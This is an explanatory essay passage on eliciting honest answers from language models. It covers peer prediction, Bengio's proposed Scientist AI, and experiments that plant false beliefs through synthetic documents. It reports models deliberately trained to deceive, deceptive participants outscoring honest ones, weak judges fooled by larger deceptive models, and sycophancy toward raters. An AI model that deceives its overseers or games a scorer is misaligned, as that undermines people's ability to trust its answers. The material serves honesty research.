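The source is the participant being scored, and the target is the one whose answer the expert predicts. Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2 before reading the source's answer and 0.4 afterward. The source earns ln 2, or about 0.69. If a misleading answer instead lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. The method repeats this for every pair of participants and adds up the scores.

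Participants don't have to predict anything, unlike in the Bayesian truth serum. The expert only has to judge how much one answer helps predict another, so it doesn't need to know the right answer. An informed and honest answer should help more than a lie, because other honest participants are responding to the same facts.

The first of Qiu and colleagues' two guarantees assumes that all participants and experts begin with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Under this assumption, no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Participants also can't expect to do better in any other stable situation, such as one where they all coordinate their lies.

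The second guarantee allows models to start with different beliefs, but it needs many of them. Their beliefs must come independently from the same population, and they can't differ without limit. If there are n participants and m experts, both numbers must be at least:

(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ)

I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, and L₀ limits how much the models' beliefs can differ. |A| is the number of possible answers. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can then expect to gain more than ε by being dishonest.

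If I₀ + L₀ is 2, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and there are four possible answers, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. Smaller groups may work, because the theorem gives a sufficient number, not the minimum. But the main training experiment used only four participants and one expert, so whether it worked has to be judged from evidence rather than from this guarantee.

### Restoring honesty in a small model

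In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made Llama 3.1 8B deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers that models had written to mislead. They then tried to undo this without telling it which answers were right. Four copies of the original model, one of which had been told to deceive, answered questions. A tiny model with 135 million parameters served as the expert. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the high-scoring answer.

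This recovered most of the model's lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on the judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model that graded the answers directly. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Qiu and colleagues explain why such a weak expert can help by comparing it to a juror who relies on a witness. A capable juror can work out much of the case alone, so an honest witness adds little, but a less capable juror has to rely on the testimony, so the witness's honesty matters more. Direct grading, by contrast, works poorly with a weak judge, because a judge that can't work out the answer is easy to fool. Such judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times.

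A stronger expert sometimes made the method worse. In a separate test, scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with whether individual answers were correct. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on questions with known answers and choosing the best. Contested claims don't have known answers, so a researcher would have to hope that an expert chosen on mathematics or biology would also work on politics.

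The method can also fail if too many participants lie. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. A smaller expert resisted this better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

### Why peer prediction might work where voting failed

Peer prediction was tested on an easier task than the crowds of models. The 8-billion-parameter model could answer many of the questions before the researchers taught it to deceive, and three of the four participants were still trying to answer correctly, so the method only had to recover what the model had already learned. The crowds had to do better than a model's ordinary single answer, including on the expert questions, which every model usually got wrong. Qiu and colleagues also found that the same training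 had little effect on a model that hadn't learned to deceive, so the training doesn't seem to teach a model much it hadn't already learned.

The expert also read whole answers, typically 300 to 1,000 words long and including the reasoning, rather than just a yes or a no. A false conclusion may be as common as a true one, but it could be harder to support with reasoning that helps predict what other models will write.

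Neither advantage removes the problem of shared errors. If every participant sincerely gives the same popular misconception, each answer will help the expert predict the others, so all the answers will score well. In the two guarantees, a participant is honest if it reports its own answer, even if that answer is false.

The results by subject fit this concern. The table shows the correlation between models' average peer prediction scores and their average accuracy.

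| Subject | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues think the method works better in science and mathematics because models' starting assumptions differ less there. Shared misconceptions could also explain this, since people and models are more likely to repeat a popular myth about history than a popular mistake in a long calculation. Under either explanation, the method may work poorly on contested claims, where starting assumptions differ most.

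### Testing the methods on contested claims

None of these studies tested the methods on contested claims. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the surprisingly popular rule for legal and historical disputes, but their test questions had known answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked about facts, common sense and events whose outcomes had since become known. Qiu and colleagues included questions from philosophy and law, but only ones with an answer key.

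The lack of tests is understandable, because a researcher needs to know the right answer to tell whether a method found it. One solution is to ask about claims that people disagree on now but that evidence will later settle, such as whether a new policy will raise employment. Researchers would record people's answers, their predictions of others' answers, and their political party. Once the outcome was known, they could check whether the surprisingly popular answer was right more often than the majority answer, especially when a small political group held it. Models could answer the same questions, but researchers would have to save their answers before the outcome was known, because a later model's training data might include it.

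Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using models' predictions of one another's answers as a warning rather than as a way to choose an answer. If a model predicts that other models will agree on a question where shared mistakes are likely, an assistant could look for outside evidence before replying. This would help with the factual parts of the death penalty debate, for example, but not the moral parts.

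## Training a model to separate claims from facts

Voting and peer prediction use the answers models already give. A developer could instead change the training so that a model learns from the start that most of its training text consists of things people said, some of them false.

The argument for training a model to separate claims from facts starts with how developers usually train assistants, partly by having people rate their answers. Suppose a rater believes that people use only 10 percent of their brains. An assistant could earn good ratings by giving the answer that its internal state represents as true, or by predicting what the rater would say. The two methods give the same answer on most questions, but they differ on this one, and predicting the rater's answer earns a better rating. When raters can't check an answer, their ratings don't show which method the model has learned.

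Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers have looked for that knowledge with probes, but a probe can pick up a character's opinion instead of the truth. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio (2025) gives a statistical reason for the difficulty: we can reliably ask a model about the kinds of things that appeared in its training examples, but those examples show what people wrote and rarely whether it was true.

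### Storing text as things people said

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new kind of model called Scientist AI. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded, leads the work. The model's core, called the Predictor, would learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true instead of predicting the next word (LawZero, *The Case for Scientist AI*).

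Before training, software would rewrite the training text as two kinds of record. A *communication act* records that a source said something, along with details such as the place and date. A factual record states something about the world directly. Only direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven statements would become factual records. Nearly everything else, including the claims in scientific papers, would become a communication act.

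| Original text | Record |
|---|---|
| A forum post says people use 10 percent of their brains | A forum user wrote, on this date, that people use 10 percent of their brains |
| The Flat Earth Society's website says the Earth is accelerating upward | The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward |
| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said "Red is the best color" |
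| A thermometer reads 21°C | The thermometer read 21°C |

The rewriting turns a claim that may be false into a true record that the forum user wrote it. The model can learn from this record without having to accept the claim.

For each record of a source asserting a claim x, the model also has to estimate the probability that x is true. The truth of x is a *latent variable*, meaning that the model must infer it because the data don't include it. A component called the Explainer proposes other hidden causes, such as the source's motives, and training favors the hypotheses that best explain all the records together. After training, a user can ask for the probability that x is true or for what a particular person would say about it.

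In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Bengio gives the example of many people saying that the Earth is flat. The model would have to consider the possibility that they are right, but it would also have to explain everything else known about the planet. The best explanation of both their statements and the other evidence is that these people belong to a group that shares a false belief.

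The design therefore separates three statements: Anna said x, Anna believes x, and x is true. Only the first appears in the data. Bengio and colleagues treat people's beliefs and intentions as things a model can only infer, so a belief report would be an estimate with its own probability. If a politician praises a policy only to win votes, a good model would assign a high probability to her having praised it and a low probability to her believing in it, while its probability that the policy works could be high or low.

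LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes training that would never reward a model for the effects of its answers, so flattering the user would earn no reward. This removes one cause of sycophancy, though a model could still make errors that happen to please someone.

### From a source's word to a probability

The Predictor's target is the probability that Bayes' rule would give after taking all the records into account. For a single source, the rule is:

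new odds of x = old odds of x × P(source says x | x is true) / P(source says x | x is false)

Suppose x starts at even odds, and a source would assert it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Hearing the source assert x multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.3, or 2.67, which raises the probability of x to 73 percent. What a second source adds depends on why that source repeats the claim:

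| Who has asserted x | Effect of the second source on the odds | Probability of x |
|---|---|---|
| The first source only | none | 73% |
| The first source and a partisan who would say x regardless | × 1 | 73% |
| The first source and an equally reliable, independent one | × 2.67 | 88% |
| The first source and someone who always copies it | × 1 | 73% |
| The first source and someone who copies it half the time | × 1.38 | 79% |

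The source in the last row copies the first source half the time and otherwise judges independently, with the same reliability. If the first source asserts x, this one also asserts it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 when x is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 when x is false.

A model that mistakes copies for independent sources can become far too confident. If it treats ten websites repeating one report as independent, its estimate of the probability that the report is true rises from 73 percent to more than 99.99 percent. Dates and names in the records could help a model detect that nine of the sites published later and used the same wording.

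The same numbers show how training could teach the model to discount a partisan. If the model gives x probability p, it should expect the first source to assert x with probability 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p). This rises with p, so when the source does assert x, training pushes p up. If a partisan asserts x with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true, the prediction is 0.9p + 0.9(1 − p), which is 0.9 for every p, so the partisan's statement gives the model no reason to change p.

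In practice, the model has to estimate reliability figures such as 0.8 and 0.3 from each source's other claims, especially those that measurements have settled. This is hard when sources form two equally large camps, with everyone in one saying x and everyone in the other denying it. It could be that x is true and the first camp is reliable, or that x is false and the second camp is. Both explanations fit the statements equally well, so the probability of x stays where it started unless the camps have different records on other matters. Even then, a good record on measurable questions may say little about a camp's judgement on a question that nobody can measure.

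Bengio and colleagues expect facts to provide most of the explanation for statements, because one fact can account for many statements in different places and languages. Krestnikov's results with small models are a reason for caution. When the errors in the training data all followed one false rule, the models usually learned no preference for correct solutions. The models had ordinary training, so the results don't test this proposal, but the claims of a political camp or a popular myth can be as consistent as that false rule.

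### Claims that may be neither true nor false

One objection is that the method depends on a disputed philosophical view. Some philosophers think that "torture is wrong" is true or false in the same way as a claim about the weather. Others, called non-cognitivists, think it expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. Assigning probabilities to the truth of such statements seems to assume that the non-cognitivists are wrong.

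Bengio and colleagues reply that the records don't depend on this dispute, because everyone can agree that a particular person said torture is wrong, whether or not that can be a matter of fact. The method likewise treats "Red is the best color" as something a person said, which may express only a preference. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument about accuracy to claims that are true or false, and don't promise that the model will discover moral truths.

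The reply shows how to store moral statements, but not what the model should do with them next. When someone asserts a claim, the rules require the model to estimate whether it is true. Whoever labels the statements must therefore take a position on the philosophical question of whether "torture is wrong" is a claim or a preference. If it is labeled a claim, the model must give a probability for something that may have no truth value. If it is labeled a preference, the model can report who holds it, but a user can't ask whether it is true.

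The labels could at least separate the factual and moral parts of the death penalty debate. The claim about deterrence would get a probability, while the claim that justice requires executions could remain a communication act, so the model could describe who makes it and why.

### Whether "true" would keep its meaning

Another objection is that the training data would contain very few factual records outside mathematics and science. In politics and history, it would contain almost nothing except communication acts. If a user asked in the factual form whether a policy had worked, the model might not have learned what the question means.

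Bengio and colleagues reply that the model would get practice in every subject, because it has to estimate the truth of each claim it reads about. They also argue that language would keep the meaning of "x is true" fixed, because the same words appear inside the communication act and in the hidden statement. The model's estimate also has to fit paraphrases and translations of the claim, measurements that bear on it, and other claims that imply or contradict it. An estimate of something other than truth would explain all this less well.

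That argument is weaker where measurements are scarce. Suppose the model's "x is true" gradually came to mean "respected sources accept x". In a subject where the data consist only of statements, this meaning would pass many of the same checks, because respected sources accept a claim whatever language it is written in and usually reject its opposite. The model would then be reporting what certain people would say, which is the problem the method was supposed to solve. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might prove hardest, he named this kind of drift. He has arguments that it shouldn't happen, but said he could not completely rule it out.

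Bengio and colleagues say their claims about meaning are assumptions that researchers should test. They suggest asking about the same claim as a communication act ("someone said x") and as a fact ("x is true"), to check that the model distinguishes the two. They also suggest checking that answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations, and testing the factual form on subjects where the model was trained on almost nothing but communication acts.

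A test for drift needs claims that respected sources once accepted but that later evidence overturned. Given that evidence, but no later statements accepting it, a model that had learned "true" should lower its estimate for the claim. There would be much less reason to expect this from a model that had learned "respected sources accept it."

### What the guarantee covers

Bengio and colleagues call a prediction honest if it matches the Bayesian probability given the data and the model's starting assumptions. An honest prediction can still be wrong. If every source repeats the same misconception and no measurement contradicts it, an honest model will give it a high probability. Peer prediction has a similar weakness.

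Bengio and colleagues' main result about accuracy is that the model is overconfident less and less often with more training. For example, it becomes increasingly rare for the model to give a claim more than 95 percent probability when the data justify less than 90 percent. But the proof assumes that the model's estimates converge on the Bayesian ones for nearly all the questions people ask it. They don't say how much training a real model would need, and the model could still make a confident mistake on a rare question.

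In his talk, Bengio explains the guarantee using three possible answers: "true", "false" and "unknown". With unlimited data and computing power, a user could trust a confident "true" or "false". "Unknown" is less informative, because the model might be able to work out the answer and still not give it. Bengio therefore says the method does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. He considers it sufficient for safety, because people can block an AI's action whenever the model gives no confident answer about whether the action would be harmful.

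A second gap is that a model might hold information that it can't put into words. The Explainer can state hidden causes only in sentences. Those sentences have to contribute to the prediction, but they might still leave out some of what the internal state contains. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this too.

For contested claims, "unknown" would often be the right answer. The model might assign a probability near the middle to the claim that AI will have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, because the data don't settle it. Bengio proposes having the model judge statements such as "the probability is between 40 and 60 percent", so a user who asked for more could get a range. That range would still depend partly on the model's starting assumptions, and reasonable people could start from different ones.

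### Training on documents marked as false

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. When 80,000 Hours asked whether LawZero could soon train a "scrappy" first version, Bengio said this was exactly the plan and that LawZero needed to show results on a small scale first. The best available evidence therefore comes from researchers who labeled training text for other purposes.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make models accept false claims. For each claim, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, they usually generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the words. The model then often applied the claim in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven. For many claims, it also kept to the false version after another model argued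 against it for several turns.

The researchers then wrote at the top of every document that it was meant to make language models believe something false. In a longer version of this label, they also identified which parts were untrue. The labels made the model less likely to accept claims that plainly contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible claims. The model could understand the labels, since it easily recognized the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

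The apparent quality of the source made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model accepted the claims about equally often. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance somewhat on some tests. Earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues had suggested that models can learn to trust more reliable-looking sources, but Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same false claim, so the model didn't need to distinguish good sources from bad to predict them better.

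One change that did protect the model was to put the false story in the instructions at the start of each training conversation, say that it was false, and tell the model to pretend that it was true. When the researchers later removed the instructions, the model no longer gave the false claims as true. The method worked less well with documents, where it kept the model from accepting the most obviously false claims but only weakened its acceptance of the others.

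Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend let the model learn the false material as part of a role, without changing its ordinary answers. A simpler possibility is that, when the prompt already contains the false story, the model can predict the rest of the conversation by copying from it and has less need to learn the story. But copying probably can't explain the whole difference, because the longer warning label also summarized the false story and had little effect.

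### How far the result applies to a different objective

Slocum and colleagues trained the model to predict the words of each document. Suppose a document carries a warning label and then says that bakers use 450°F. To predict "450" well, the model has to learn the number, whether or not the document is honest. This training doesn't reward the model for saying what temperature bakers really use, and even a clear warning label may not change that.

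Scientist AI would estimate whether a source made a claim and, separately, whether the claim is true. If one forger wrote 40,000 documents, the right conclusion would be that they all came from one dishonest source, so the number of documents should hardly matter. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the proposal, but it does show that adding "someone said" to ordinary training text may not be enough, and that the proposal depends heavily on the separate estimate of truth.

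The experiment also leaves open whether a neural network that learns to predict "source S said 450°F" tens of thousands of times might still become more likely to answer 450 when someone asks about cakes. Bengio and colleagues plan to train the Predictor from scratch, so that it would use the two forms of record from the beginning, whereas Slocum and colleagues started with an assistant that had already been trained. Finding out how much this difference matters would require training both versions.

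Another experiment shows that a model can learn a general rule from labels. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model to act on any claim inside a "facts" tag. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims. Each document began with its claim in the tag. They also included some true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Then they tested the model on claims it had never seen.

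| Claims used in training | Answers that treated a new tagged claim as true without citing the tag |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

These figures are for simple questions. Under pressure, the model gave up the claims more readily than models trained on a single claim. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the effect was weaker on claims from public datasets. Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's internal state and found that words such as "false" and "wrong" rarely appeared there while the model repeated a tagged claim.

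The variety of claims may explain why this label worked when the warnings did not. The label indicated which claim the next document would support, so attending to it improved the model's predictions. The warnings stayed much the same across documents about a single claim, so they were far less useful for prediction. However, Sutradhar and Roger taught a model to accept what a label presents as fact, whereas Scientist AI most needs to read a claim without accepting it.

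A direct test could use an invented world in which the researcher decides what is true. Some sources would assert true claims 80 percent of the time and false ones 30 percent of the time, some would copy others, and some would always support their own side. One model would train on the plain text and another on labeled records with the extra estimate of truth. The researcher could then check whether each model's probabilities come close to 73 percent after one source, 88 percent after two independent sources, and 73 percent when the second source copied the first. The researcher could also ask both models what each source had said, to see whether they could still report claims they had rated unlikely.

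### Who decides what counts as verified

Labeling mistakes matter more once a model learns to rely on the labels. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labels must achieve but have not written a finished algorithm for assigning them. They expect occasional errors and suggest checking the data for suspicious records. By default, they treat text as a communication act, which limits the damage from a false claim because the claim is recorded only as something somebody said. If a false claim were put in the factual form, the model would treat it as an observation and adjust its other estimates to fit it.

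The standard could also become looser in practice. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that existing language models could label the data for a first version, starting with facts that 99.9 percent of people would accept, and Bengio agreed with the general plan. That is a looser standard than measurement or proof, because it counts a claim as fact when almost everyone believes it. Few popular myths would meet that threshold, but a labeling model would have to estimate how many people agree, and models' estimates of what people believe are often wrong.

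A developer could also misuse the labels deliberately. Chinese models already present the government's account of the Tiananmen Square protests as fact. If a developer put that account in the factual form, the model could be honest in Bengio's sense and still repeat it, because its answers would match its training data. Outsiders would have to inspect the labels to discover this.

Survey results also need careful labeling. When Pew reports that 17 percent of US adults expect AI to have a positive impact on the country, it is safest to record that Pew reported this figure, with the date and the wording of the question. The true share of adults who held that view is a separate hidden quantity, which the model would estimate from Pew's figure, other polls and what it has learned about polling errors. The model would estimate separately whether those adults are right.
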